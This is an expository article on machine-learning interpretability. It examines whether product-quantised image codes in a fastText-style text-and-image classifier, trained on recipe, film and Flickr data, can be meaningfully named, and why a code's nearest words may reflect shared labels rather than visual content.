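# Do discrete image codes make text-and-image classifiers easier to interpret?

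## Background: classifiers that read text and images together

A text-and-image classifier assigns a label to an item that has both words and a picture, such as a web page or a social media post. The label may be a topic, a genre or a tag. Researchers call each kind of input a modality, and they call a classifier that takes more than one kind multi-modal.

For example, a classifier may receive a web page with cooking instructions and one photograph, and have to identify the dish from 101 options, such as pad thai and filet mignon. Wang, Kumar and colleagues built the dataset for this task, UPMC Food-101, and described it in *Recipe Recognition with Large Multimodal Food Dataset* (2015). They searched Google Images for the name of each dish plus the word "recipes", collected the first 1,000 pictures, dropped the very small ones and saved the pages the pictures came from. They did not clean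 the results by hand, and they estimated that about 5% of the pictures in each category were irrelevant.

The words were much more informative than the pictures. A classifier that used only weighted word counts got 82.06% of the test items right, one that used only the picture got 40.21%, and a blend of the two scores got 85.10%. Wang and colleagues attribute the high text score partly to how they collected pages. A search for "hamburger recipes" mostly returns pages containing the word "hamburger", so the text alone reveals much of the answer.

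### Words and pictures as vectors

A classifier calculates with numbers, so words and pictures both have to become numbers first. The simplest scheme represents each word as a long row of zeros with a single one in a position unique to that word. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a drawback of this scheme, which is that near-synonyms are exactly as far apart as unrelated words. The usual remedy is an embedding, a shorter vector of real numbers that training adjusts so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. When Wang and colleagues trained embeddings of 200 numbers on their recipe pages, the closest word to "ravioli" was "gnocchi" and the closest to "sushi" was "nigiri". They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

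The text classifier fastText, which Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, consists of word embeddings and very little else. It looks up the embedding of every word in the document, averages them, and multiplies the average by a matrix of weights to get one score per class:

$$o = W U x_t$$

Here x_t has one entry for each word in the vocabulary, holding that word's share of the document. The columns of U are the word embeddings, so Ux_t is their average, weighted by those shares. W has one row for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores in o into probabilities. Training adjusts U and W together until the right classes get high probabilities.

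This calculation ignores word order, unless the user adds short word sequences as extra "words". Ignoring order makes training fast. Joulin and colleagues trained fastText on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary multicore processor, and its accuracy was often on a par with that of neural networks that need far more computation. The arithmetic is also easy to follow. In a page of N words, each occurrence of "glaze" changes the score for doughnuts by the product of the embedding of "glaze" and the doughnut row of W, divided by N.

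Images have no fixed vocabulary to look up, so classifiers commonly reuse a network trained for another task. In *Efficient Large-Scale Multi-Modal Classification*, Kiela, Grave and colleagues (2018) ran the recipe photographs through ResNet-152, a 152-layer network already trained to sort photographs from a large collection, ImageNet, into object categories. They discarded the network's final classification and kept the 2,048 numbers it computes just before that. These numbers are the image's embedding. Each is a continuous feature, meaning that it can take any value within its range.

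Wang and colleagues had already found that features from an ImageNet network beat the best older, hand-designed image features on their recipes, by 33.91% to 28.59%, even though ImageNet contains very few food pictures. A deeper network raised the figure to 40.21%.

### Fusion, and three datasets to test it on

Fusion is the step at which the classifier combines what it has from the text with what it has from the image. The additive version is the simplest of those that Kiela and colleagues tried:

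$$o = W(U x_t + V x_v)$$

The vector x_v holds the 2,048 image numbers, scaled to unit length, and the matrix V converts them into a vector as long as a word embedding (20 or 100 numbers in these experiments). Multiplying out gives WUx_t + WVx_v, so the image's scores are added to the text's. Each image number has a fixed weight for each dish, regardless of the page's text, which makes 206,848 weights in all. Anyone with the model can therefore list which image numbers raised a page's score for "donuts", and by how much, but the list doesn't show what those numbers represent.

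Gated fusion squeezes the vector from one modality into values between 0 and 1 and multiplies the other modality's vector by them, entry by entry. The text can then turn parts of the image signal up or down, or the image can do the same to the text. This method simplifies a unit that Arevalo, Montes-y-Gómez and colleagues proposed in *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion* (2017). Bilinear fusion multiplies every entry of the text vector by every entry of the image vector and gives each product its own weight, which captures combinations of the two but makes the last layer far larger. With either method, an entry in the image vector no longer has one fixed effect on a score, because the effect depends on the accompanying text.

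Kiela and colleagues compared these methods on three datasets. Food101 is the recipe collection. MM-IMDB, which Arevalo and colleagues assembled, has a plot outline and a poster for each of 25,959 films, and the classifier predicts each film's genres, which average 2.48 per film. FlickrTag consists of photographs from the website Flickr, most with a short caption, and the classifier predicts the tags that users attached. Because FlickrTag is so large, Kiela and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on one tenth of it, FlickrTag-1. For the same reason, they used a smaller network, ResNet-34, for both versions, which represents each picture with 512 numbers.

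| Dataset | Training items | Validation items | Test items | Text only | Image only | Additive | Bilinear with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 | 58,131 | 6,452 | 21,519 | 88.0% | 56.7% | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| MM-IMDB | 15,552 | 2,608 | 7,799 | 58.8% | 49.3% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| FlickrTag-1 | 7,166,110 | 48,048 | 48,471 | 23.0% | 12.4% | 26.8% | 28.6% |
| FlickrTag | 70,243,104 | 656,687 | 621,444 | 36.7% | – | – | – |

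Text alone beats images alone on every dataset, and including the image with the text always helps. It helps most on FlickrTag-1, probably because a caption there has about 13 words, compared with about 1,700 for a recipe page. On recipes, the most elaborate fusion method scores only 0.4 points higher than plain addition. Kiela and colleagues label all these scores accuracy, although Arevalo and colleagues had scored the film task with f-scores, which account for both missed genres and false ones. The recipe scores are still competitive. *Batch Augmentation with Unimodal Fine-tuning for Multimodal Learning* (2025) reports 92.63% with text and image, though it used only the page titles as text, so the results are not strictly comparable.

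Multiplying by V is slow when there are millions of photographs, so Kiela and colleagues also tried replacing the image embedding with a few discrete codes. They obtained these codes by product quantisation, and fastText handles them like words. They presented easier interpretation as a side effect.

Designers of much larger systems still choose between continuous features and discrete codes. The conventional design in 2026 attaches an image encoder to a language model and passes it continuous vectors. Other models turn the picture into discrete tokens and process them like text, and some that also generate images use discrete codes as an intermediate step. In *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that, with enough codes per image patch, their discrete version averaged 65.3 on eight benchmarks, against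 64.6 for the continuous features it was made from. Many researchers had assumed that discrete tokens must lose meaning. Product quantisation was one of the methods the study compared. The 2018 classifier is tiny next to such models, so a person can follow everything it does with a code after the look-up, which is one average and one matrix multiplication.

### Why a single image number is hard to name

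Researchers often call one number in a layer's output a "neuron" or "unit". To find out what a unit responds to, they usually collect the images that give it its highest values and look for a common theme. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) did this with the top 100 images for units in a layer of the image network Inception V3. That layer also has 2,048 units. Unit 16 had an easily named theme, elliptical shapes of many sorts. Unit 35 responded to apples, sports scenes and a few net-like patterns. Most of the units they analysed were mixed to some degree.

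Such units are called polysemantic, and they also occur in newer models. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows one that responds strongly to both doughnuts and carrots. How common polysemantic units are depends on the network and on how strictly one counts. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), researchers inspected 128 randomly chosen units of an image classifier by hand and judged 31% polysemantic. The other 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts.

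One reason for the mixing is that a linear classifier's scores don't depend on how information is spread over the numbers. For any invertible matrix A, replacing the image vector x_v with Ax_v and the matrix V with VA⁻¹ leaves every score the same, though each number is now a blend of the old ones. Zhou and Klindt (2026) proved a related result in *Complete or Sparse*. Under idealised assumptions, a network with enough units that reaches the best possible classification loss recovers the underlying factors in the data, but only up to a linear mixture. To get one factor per unit, they needed further conditions, among them non-negative values, a pressure towards small activations and exactly as many units as factors. ResNet's 2,048 values are non-negative, but nobody knows how many factors there are in photographs, and the number is unlikely to be exactly 2,048.

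*Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) starts from a more hopeful version of the same idea. It assumes that the meaningful factors are already in the embedding, spread over many coordinates, and that a suitable change of coordinates would reveal them.

A second difficulty is that the numbers are rarely fully off. Each of ResNet's 2,048 numbers is one filter's average response across the whole picture. As *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) explains, the network sets negative responses to zero before averaging, so the number is exactly zero only if the filter had no positive response anywhere. There is also no clear gap between "on" and "off". *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) plots the values of 15 random units from another image network, GoogLeNet, and each plot has a single hump, with no separate peak for images that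 contain the feature.

Names drawn from a unit's top images, the ones that activate it most strongly, are less informative than they look. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method for describing units automatically, gave descriptions that fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images in the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different concepts, even for the most interpretable units of a ResNet-50. In preliminary experiments for *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) saw that networks use several ranges of a unit's values to reach a decision, not just the highest. The additive classifier does this by construction, because a number at a tenth of its maximum adds a tenth of its maximum contribution to the score, whether or not the picture shows anything that fits the name.

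The evidence conflicts on whether units that are off more often are easier to name. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that more interpretable units are more sparsely active, measuring interpretability by how close together a unit's top images lie. *Scale Alone* counts how often a unit is at zero and finds no strong relation with how well people recognise what it responds to. Counting zeros is the more direct test, and by that test weak background activity doesn't seem to stop people from spotting a theme, though it may still make the theme a poor account of what the unit does.

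### Three questions in one word

Researchers who call a classifier interpretable may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Experiments can show whether people can name a unit, whether it is a single number, a direction in the embedding space or a code. In the main test behind *Scale Alone*, participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine at the opposite extreme, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first set. This measures whether they recognise a pattern, which is a little less than naming it. Failure is also ambiguous, since a network's concepts need not match categories that people have words for, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

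A unit's name is faithful if it matches what the classifier does. Suppose a unit is named "doughnut" because its top images all show doughnuts, but it responds to rings. The name will then be wrong for a photograph of onion rings. Checking faithfulness means changing the unit or the picture and seeing whether the prediction moves as the name implies, on unfamiliar pictures as well as on those that suggested the name. A description can also be faithful without using names. The 206,848 image weights of the additive recipe classifier describe its arithmetic perfectly, but hardly anyone would call them an explanation.

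Does knowing the name help anyone do something, such as predict or repair a mistake? A plausible explanation can do harm. *Scale Alone* warns that explanations may give users a false sense of trust and so lead them to deploy models that fail under real conditions.

To support their claim about interpretability, Kiela and colleagues gave the words nearest to three codes from the recipe data, which pointed to doughnuts, crème brûlée and Japanese food. These examples are evidence about whether codes can be named, but the researchers did not test whether the names were faithful or whether knowing them helped anyone.

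## Turning an image embedding into codes, and what it costs

Kiela and colleagues compared each image embedding with fixed lists of vectors and recorded only which entries were nearest. Replacing a vector with its nearest entry is called quantisation, and each list is called a codebook. Different pictures with the same nearest entries get the same codes, so the replacement loses information by design.

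### Building a codebook with k-means

The entries came from k-means, a standard method for sorting vectors into k clusters. K-means starts with k vectors, called centroids. It assigns every training vector to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

For example, the values 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 can be grouped around two centroids that start at 1 and 2. At first, only the value 1 belongs to the first centroid, so the second moves to 7.25, the mean of the other four values. The value 2 is now closer to the first centroid and switches to it. The centroids then move to 1.5 and 9, where they stay. New values of 7 and 30 both get the second code, so a classifier that receives only the code gets the same input for both.

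Each round of k-means lowers or leaves unchanged the quantisation error, which is the average squared distance between a vector and its centroid. The final codebook still depends on the starting point, because k-means finds only a local optimum (Jégou, Douze and Schmid, 2011, *Product Quantization for Nearest Neighbor Search*). A code that groups doughnut pictures in one run may therefore have no exact counterpart in another.

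The procedure uses neither the recipe text nor the dish names, so a cluster contains pictures that ResNet represents similarly, whether or not people have a word for what the pictures share.

### Product quantisation

A single codebook with 256 centroids can distinguish only 256 kinds of picture, and a much larger one is impractical. Jégou and colleagues wanted 64-bit codes for searching large image collections. A single codebook would need 2⁶⁴ centroids, more than all the computer memory on Earth could store, and k-means would need several times that many training vectors.

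Product quantisation (PQ) avoids this by cutting the vector into blocks and giving each block its own small codebook. For a recipe photograph in the 2018 experiments, it works as follows:

1. Cut the 2,048 numbers into four blocks of 512, in the order in which ResNet outputs them.
2. Run k-means on each block separately, over the training pictures, to get 256 centroids per block. This happens once.
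3. For each picture, find the nearest centroid in each block.
4. Write down the block and the centroid as a token, for example "block 1, centroid 253".

Each picture becomes four tokens from a vocabulary of 4 × 256 = 1,024. Each token identifies one of 256 centroids, which takes 8 bits, so a picture takes 32 bits. The original embedding of 2,048 32-bit numbers takes 65,536 bits. The four codes can combine in 256⁴ ways, about 4.3 billion, though the program stores only 1,024 centroids. The Flickr photographs had shorter embeddings, so their blocks were 128 numbers long.

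A code is identified by both its block and its centroid number, because centroid 253 in one block is unrelated to centroid 253 in the next. In the examples from 2018, one is the code for doughnuts and the other is the code for Japanese food.

### What the classifier does with a code

The tokens join the text as extra words. The formula for the scores is almost that of fastText:

$$o = W(U x_t + \alpha U x_d)$$

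Here x_d records which codes the picture has, and α sets how much they count relative to the text. Kiela and colleagues tried values of α from 0.01 to 0.5 and kept the one that did best on validation data. The matrix U gains one column for each code, which serves as the code's embedding and is trained along with the word embeddings. The centroids only determine which pictures share a code, and the classifier learns how to use the codes from the labels.

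Each of a picture's four codes changes the score for a dish by α/4 times the product of the code's embedding and the dish's row of W. All the effects pictures can have on these scores therefore fit in a table of 1,024 codes by 101 dishes. That is 103,424 entries, half as many as the additive classifier has image weights. A code is either present or absent, which removes the faint background values that make a continuous feature hard to describe. The drawback is that a picture at the edge of a cluster counts exactly as much as one at its centre.

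This classifier adds up the codes' contributions, so if two codes indicated crème brûlée only when they occurred together, it could not use that fact. This limitation makes the classifier easier to inspect, because a person can study the codes one at a time without missing an interaction between them.

### Arbitrary blocks, and a variant that reshuffles them

The block boundaries are arbitrary. Nothing in ResNet's training makes number 512 more closely related to number 511 than to number 1,700. An engineer could reorder the outputs without changing the network's predictions, but PQ would then produce different codes.

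Jégou and colleagues tested how much it matters which numbers are grouped into the same block. They used two older image descriptors, SIFT and GIST, whose numbers come in a meaningful order, and measured how often a query's true nearest neighbour was among the first 100 search results. For GIST with eight blocks, the rate was 33.8% with the natural order, 28.6% with a random order, and 65.2% with blocks designed to keep related numbers together. For SIFT with four blocks, the rates were 59.3%, 50.1% and 64.0%. ResNet's outputs have no comparable natural order, so splitting them in their existing order is probably closer to the random case.

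Separate blocks also waste combinations when their contents are related. Suppose a vector has two numbers that are always equal. A single codebook can spread 16 centroids along the line the data lie on. PQ with four levels for each number also has 16 combinations, but if both numbers use the same levels, only four ever occur. Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*. When the data lie on a line, the error of a single codebook with K entries can shrink in proportion to 1/K², while for PQ with M blocks, where K is the number of combinations, there are cases where it shrinks no faster than 1/K^(2/M). In the recipe classifier, signs of a doughnut may be spread over all four blocks, so several codes may stand for doughnuts, each based on a quarter of the evidence.

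Kiela and colleagues were concerned that hard boundaries would lose meaning shared between blocks, so they introduced random sample product quantisation (RSPQ). It shuffles the 2,048 numbers, applies PQ, and repeats this with new shuffles. With four repetitions, each picture gets 16 tokens, or 128 bits, and if each repetition has its own codebooks, the vocabulary grows to 4,096. Any two numbers have about a one-in-four chance of being in the same block in one shuffle, and about a 68% chance of sharing a block at least once in four shuffles.

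RSPQ scored slightly higher than PQ on every dataset, but it also used four times as many codes per picture, so it is unclear whether the method or the extra codes raised the scores. Testing PQ with 16 blocks would have separated the two explanations, but Kiela and colleagues report PQ only with four.

### Blobs and visual words

The idea of giving pictures a vocabulary is older than the neural networks used here. Duygulu, Barnard and colleagues (2002), in *Object Recognition as Machine Translation*, treated picture labelling as translation between languages. They used a program to divide 4,500 photographs, each with four or five keywords, into regions, typically five to ten per photograph. They described each region by 33 measurements, such as colour, size and position, and used k-means to sort the regions into 500 clusters, which they called "blobs".

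The keywords weren't matched to regions, so Duygulu and colleagues started from a rough table of the probability of each word given each blob. They then repeatedly used the table to guess which word went with which region and recalculated it from those guesses. This produced a dictionary from blobs to words. Only 80 of the 371 vocabulary words were the most probable word for any blob. Some failures came from the measurements, in which eagles and jets, for instance, both appeared as large dark regions of roughly the same shape.

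Sivic and Zisserman applied the same idea to search in *Video Google* (2003). They quantised descriptions of small regions in film frames and indexed the resulting "visual words" the way a search engine indexes text. A user could outline an object and immediately get a ranked list of the shots that contained it. Bruni, Tran and Baroni (2014) combined counts of visual words with counts of ordinary words to model word meaning. Kiela and colleagues describe that work as similar in spirit to their own.

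Each of these earlier codes was assigned to a region of a picture, so a person can look at that region. A code from 2018 applies to the whole picture and doesn't point to any place in it, because ResNet averages over the entire photograph. If all the pictures with a given code show doughnuts on a white plate, a person can't tell from the code alone whether the doughnut or the plate matters. Region codes make this easier to tell, but each picture has many more of them.

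### Codebooks trained together with the network

Kiela and colleagues ran k-means on the output of an already trained network. Many later systems train the image network and the codebook together, a method that van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2017. *VP-VAE* (Zhai, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes how this method works and where it goes wrong. An encoder turns part of an image into a vector z, the system replaces z with the nearest codebook entry q, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from q.

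Networks learn by following gradients, which indicate how a small change in each number would affect the error. The nearest-entry step gives no useful gradient, since a small change in z usually leaves the code as it was and occasionally flips it to another. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator. It takes the gradient calculated at q and passes it to z unchanged, as if the replacement had not happened. Training also adds two terms to the error, written here as Zou and colleagues give them:

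$$\lVert \mathrm{sg}(z) - q \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z - \mathrm{sg}(q) \rVert^2$$

The symbol sg means that the program treats what is in the brackets as a constant. The first term therefore moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output, and the second moves the output towards the entry, with a strength set by β.

This arrangement often leads to codebook collapse. Entries that the encoder rarely chooses get few updates, so they match its outputs less well as it changes and become even less likely to be chosen. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the plain method used 0.2% of its 65,536 entries, about 130 codes. The best method used 99.9% of them, with less than half the quantisation error. A person may therefore have far fewer codes to interpret than the codebook's nominal size suggests.

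Some designers avoid the problem by using a fixed grid. In *ViQ*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compress each piece of an image to six numbers, then round three of them to one of eight levels and the other three to one of five, which gives 8³ × 5³ = 64,000 codes. In their tests, the grid averaged 68.7 on a set of benchmarks, against 66.5 for a learned codebook about half that size. Enlarging the learned codebook fourfold lowered its score to 65.6.

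### Accuracy and speed in 2018

| Method | Food101 | MM-IMDB | FlickrTag-1 | Training time, FlickrTag-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 88.0% | 58.8% | 23.0% | 1 min |
| PQ, 4 codes | 89.5% | 60.5% | 25.6% | 1 min |
| RSPQ, 16 codes | 89.8% | 60.7% | 26.1% | 2 min |
| Additive, continuous | 90.4% | 61.0% | 26.8% | 39 min |
| Bilinear with gate, continuous | 90.8% | 62.3% | 28.6% | 66 min |

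The fairest way to measure how much quantisation lowers the score is to compare it with additive fusion, which combines text and image in the same way but uses the continuous embedding. PQ scores 0.5 to 1.2 points lower than additive fusion, and RSPQ 0.3 to 0.7 points lower. RSPQ therefore keeps between 75% and 86% of the improvement that additive fusion gets from adding the image to the text. It keeps only 54% to 64% of the improvement that the best continuous method gets, but some of that gap arises because that method multiplies text and image features and the code-based classifier does not.

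The time saving is much larger than the loss of accuracy. For each Flickr photograph, additive fusion multiplies a vector of 512 numbers by a matrix, which takes 51,200 multiplications if the embeddings have 100 numbers. With PQ, the program looks up four embeddings and adds them. This comparison covers only training the classifier. Every method also needs ResNet to process each photograph beforehand, and the codes need a run of k-means.

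Kiela and colleagues then trained on all of FlickrTag, where PQ scored 38.9% and RSPQ 39.4%, against 36.7% for text alone. RSPQ's 2.7-point gain over text means a correct prediction on 16,778 more test items. They report no result for continuous embeddings on the full dataset, so how quantising affects accuracy at that scale is unknown. At four bytes per number, the continuous embeddings of the roughly 71.5 million photographs would fill about 146 gigabytes, while their PQ codes fit in less than 0.3 gigabytes.

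These small losses show that four codes retain most of the image information that a simple classifier could use beyond the text. Most of the performance in all three tasks comes from the text, so the losses could be small even if four codes described a photograph poorly.

### How many bits a picture needs

The 2026 systems answer detailed questions about images, including questions about printed text, so they place much heavier demands on the codes. They divide an image into small patches and give each patch one or more codes. A bit budget measures how much the codes could convey at most. With L codes per patch, each from a codebook of C entries, the budget is

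$$B = L \log_2 C$$

Doubling the number of codes doubles the budget, while doubling the size of a codebook adds only one bit per code.

Zou and colleagues found that quantisation error, which many researchers had used to judge codes, is a poor guide to what a language model can do with them. They quantised the output of one image network in several ways, trained the same language model on each set of codes, and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. One of the methods was residual quantisation, in which the first code describes the vector roughly, the second describes what the first missed, and so on. They also tried keeping only every other code from a set of eight.

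| Codes kept for each patch | Bits | Quantisation error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code from a single codebook | 14 | 0.027 | 51.2 |
| Residual codes 1, 3, 5 and 7 | 56 | 0.028 | 59.3 |
| Residual codes 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 56 | 0.246 | 60.7 |
| All eight residual codes | 112 | 0.016 | 64.0 |

The half of the set without the first, rough code has an error about nine times as large, yet it scores slightly higher than the other half. Zou and colleagues explain that the language model receives the number of each code instead of the reconstructed vector, and learns an embedding for that number from scratch, as fastText did in 2018. The score therefore depends on whether the codes separate pictures that need different answers, and a code can do that even if its centroid is far from the original vector.

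Fang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Across 13 quantisation methods with equal bit budgets, lower quantisation error went with better reconstructed images, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The two results are compatible, because Fang and colleagues feed the quantised vector to a decoder that reconstructs the image, so an error in the vector directly harms the reconstruction. The experiment by Zou and colleagues is the closer parallel for a classifier that only looks up codes.

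Larger budgets helped considerably, up to a point:

| Codes per patch | Bits | Residual | PQ | Factorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 59.8 | 57.5 | – |
| 4 | 56 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| 8 | 112 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| 16 | 224 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 65.3 |

The continuous features scored 64.6. Residual quantisation and PQ gain little from the last doubling. Zou and colleagues say this is because later residual codes describe smaller and smaller leftovers, and PQ blocks become narrower. Their method, factorised vector quantisation, gives each codebook a different fixed mixture of all the numbers in the vector. The mixtures stay the same length however many codebooks there are, and before quantisation they together preserve the whole vector. RSPQ (2018) was designed with a similar aim, but it reshuffled the numbers without mixing them.

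The factorised method beats the continuous features only at 16 codes per patch, and by a small margin of 0.7 points. PQ comes within 0.3 points of the continuous features. Scores also depend on more than the bit budget, since another single-codebook method with the same 14 bits averaged 41.9, more than nine points below the single-codebook method in the first table.

Discrete codes have the most trouble with fine print. Yu and colleagues' discrete encoder matched the best continuous encoder in their comparison on average (63.9 against 63.8), but scored 711 against its 757 on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images. They attribute the remaining gap on such tasks to discrete tokens in general. Zou and colleagues attribute it to the limited number of bits in the codes, and their evidence is stronger. With the image features held fixed, their OCRBench score rose from 367 with one code per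 patch to 663 with sixteen, close to the 676 of the continuous features. In a separate comparison, using language models the same size as Yu and colleagues', they scored 791.

Speed is still an advantage, though a smaller one than in 2018. Yu and colleagues compute the codes once, before training, and store them in 1/96 of the space of the raw images. Whole training steps were more than 20% faster than with a common continuous encoder when sequences were short, and more than 40% faster when they were long. Much of the remaining computation is in the language model, which the codes don't make smaller.

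### More bits, more to read

Adding bits makes codes competitive with continuous features but also harder for a person to survey. Someone who spent a minute on each of the 2018 recipe classifier's 1,024 codes would finish in about 17 hours. The largest factorised version has 16 codebooks of 16,384 entries, or 262,144 codes, which would take more than two years of full-time work at the same pace. It assigns 16 codes to each patch, so an image of 256 patches has 4,096.

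A designer can divide a fixed number of bits among a few codes from large codebooks or many codes from small ones. At one extreme, a single code stands for the whole vector. Pictures that share a code then resemble each other in every respect that the network records, which ought to make the code fairly easy to name, but 32 bits would require 4.3 billion such codes. At the other extreme, every number in the vector has its own codebook. The vocabulary can then be tiny, but each code is only a range of values of one number, and many of those numbers respond to unrelated things. PQ lies between the two. Jégou and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of bits, fewer blocks with more centroids gave a lower quantisation error, so the smaller vocabularies also had higher error.

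Longer combinations of codes matter more in some models than in others. The 2018 classifier adds the codes' effects together, so each of the 16 codes can be looked up separately. A language model can respond to a code differently depending on the other codes in the patch, the neighbouring patches and the question. With residual codes, each later code also describes a correction to the earlier ones, and the same correction may mean different things for a doughnut and a bowl of soup. In such cases, a complete dictionary of single codes would still leave out much of what the model does with them.

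## Why a code's nearest words look meaningful

The 2018 classifier keeps its codes and its words in the same table of embeddings, U, so a program can compute the cosine similarity between any code and any word. Kiela and colleagues reasoned that if a code stands for pictures that look like doughnuts, its embedding should be close to those of words about doughnuts. They listed the five nearest words for three codes from the recipe data:

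| Code | Nearest words, with cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Block 0, centroid 253 | donuts 0.987, doughnuts 0.981, donut 0.980, doughnut 0.979, donuts? 0.939 |
| Block 0, centroid 13 | crème 0.933, ramekins 0.928, brulee 0.925, brûlée 0.916, custards 0.916 |
| Block 1, centroid 253 | oishii 0.905, shoga 0.885, tenkasu 0.884, octopus 0.883, aonori 0.881 |

They concluded from this that their method lets people interpret the visual features a classifier detects. They called this "difficult to achieve with standard convolutional features", such as ResNet's continuous outputs.

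Kiela and colleagues give only these fifteen words as evidence. If the table comes from their main setting, it covers 3 of 1,024 codes. They don't say how they chose the three, and they report no random sample of codes, no human ratings and no control, such as the nearest words that codes get after being shuffled among the pages.

The last list includes octopus, tenkasu (scraps of fried batter), shoga (ginger) and aonori (green seaweed), which are ingredients of takoyaki, a ball-shaped Japanese snack. Takoyaki, doughnuts and crème brûlée are all among the 101 dishes in the dataset, so each list centres on a single label. The word closest to the takoyaki code is "oishii", Japanese for "delicious", which doesn't name anything visible in a photograph. The look of a doughnut also wouldn't explain why the first list includes "donuts?", with its question mark. But one would expect to find both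 words on pages with the matching label.

### All the words and codes on a page move in the same direction

The training rule can explain why a code's nearest words look meaningful, even if the code's pictures look nothing like what those words name. This follows from the loss that Kiela and colleagues minimised, though they don't make this argument and no published study appears to have tested it on their classifier.

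For each page, that loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct dish. Let p be the list of predicted probabilities for all 101 dishes, and let e_y be a list with a one for the correct dish and zeros elsewhere. A training step on the page then changes the embedding of each of its codes by

$$\Delta u_{\text{code}} = \eta \, \frac{\alpha}{4} \, W^\top (e_y - p)$$

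and the embedding of a word that makes up a share s of the text by

$$\Delta u_{\text{word}} = \eta \, s \, W^\top (e_y - p)$$

η is the learning rate, and α/4 is again the weight of a single code. Both formulas end with the same factor, which is the correct dish's row of W minus the average of all the rows, weighted by their predicted probabilities. This factor is large when the classifier gets the page wrong and close to zero when it gives the correct dish a probability near 1.

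*word2vec Parameter Learning Explained* (Rong, 2014) derives the same rule for a model that predicts a missing word from the average embedding of the words around it. Joulin and colleagues point out that fastText has a similar design but predicts a label instead of the missing word.

On any one page, the embeddings of all the words and codes move in the same direction but by different distances. On a recipe page of 1,700 words, a code moves about 4 to 210 times as far as a word that occurs once, depending on α. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so this difference affects only how quickly an embedding leaves its random starting point.

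By the end of training, a code's embedding is its starting value plus the steps from every page whose picture has that code. A word's embedding is formed the same way from the pages that contain the word. The two embeddings will be close if their pages tend to have the same labels and the classifier makes similar errors on them. A picture's appearance affects a code's embedding only by determining which codes the picture gets.

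The formulas describe single steps, but W and p keep changing during training, so the formulas don't show whether the effect lasts to the end. Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2023) studied a similar case in *Feature Collapse*. They made up a vocabulary of 1,200 words, split equally among vegetables, dairy products and meats, and 1,000 classes, each with its own sequence of 15 food groups. They generated sentences by picking a random word from the right group for each position, so "potato" and "lettuce" were interchangeable. After training on five sentences per class, their network classified every test sentence correctly, and the words in each food group had almost identical embeddings.

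Natural language has a few very common words and many rare ones. When Laurent and colleagues imitated this, the embeddings within a group still pointed the same way, but those of common words were longer. Their cosine similarity would still be close to 1. Potatoes and lettuces don't look alike, and the network had no information about their appearance, so having the same role in the classification was enough to align their embeddings.

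Laurent and colleagues also proved that such aligned embeddings minimise the loss when the words are equally common, the data is unlimited and the set of classes is symmetrical. Their network joins the embeddings end to end, whereas the recipe classifier averages them, and few real words are fully interchangeable. The result makes the explanation more plausible but does not test it directly.

### Rings, pink boxes and white plates

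An invented example shows how far a code's nearest words can be from what its pictures show. Suppose a classifier chooses among three dishes, doughnuts, cupcakes and sushi, and each embedding has two numbers. The rows of W are (2, 0) for doughnuts, (−1, 2) for cupcakes and (−1, −2) for sushi. Early in training, the classifier gives each dish a probability of one third, and the three rows add up to zero, so the average that the rule subtracts is also zero. Training on a page therefore moves its words and codes in the direction of its dish's row.

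The word "donuts" appears on 190 doughnut pages, five cupcake pages and five sushi pages. If each page is counted once, the word's steps add up to (370, 0). "Glaze" appears on 70 doughnut pages, 25 cupcake pages and five sushi pages, which gives (110, 40). "Nori", the seaweed around sushi rolls, appears on 100 sushi pages, which gives (−100, −200).

Three codes each occur on 100 pages. One groups pictures with ring shapes, one groups pictures with pink boxes of the kind some bakeries use, and one groups pictures with white plates. Ignoring the starting values, their similarities to the three words are as follows:

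| Code | Doughnut, cupcake and sushi pages | Sum of steps | "donuts" | "glaze" | "nori" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring shapes | 90, 2, 8 | (170, −12) | 0.998 | 0.913 | −0.383 |
| Pink boxes | 90, 8, 2 | (170, 12) | 0.998 | 0.962 | −0.509 |
| White plates | 34, 33, 33 | (2, 0) | 1.000 | 0.940 | −0.447 |

All three codes have the same nearest words in the same order. Someone who saw only these words would call the box code "doughnuts", which would be wrong for a photograph of cupcakes in a pink box.

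The plate code gives the classifier almost no information, but it has the highest similarity to "donuts", because one extra doughnut page is enough to set the direction of its embedding. In a real classifier, the random starting values would probably outweigh such a small sum, and the nearest words would be arbitrary. So a code can group pictures that clearly have something in common and still have no sensible nearest words. The length of the embedding would help identify such codes, but imperfectly, because Laurent and colleagues found that length also depends on how common a word is.

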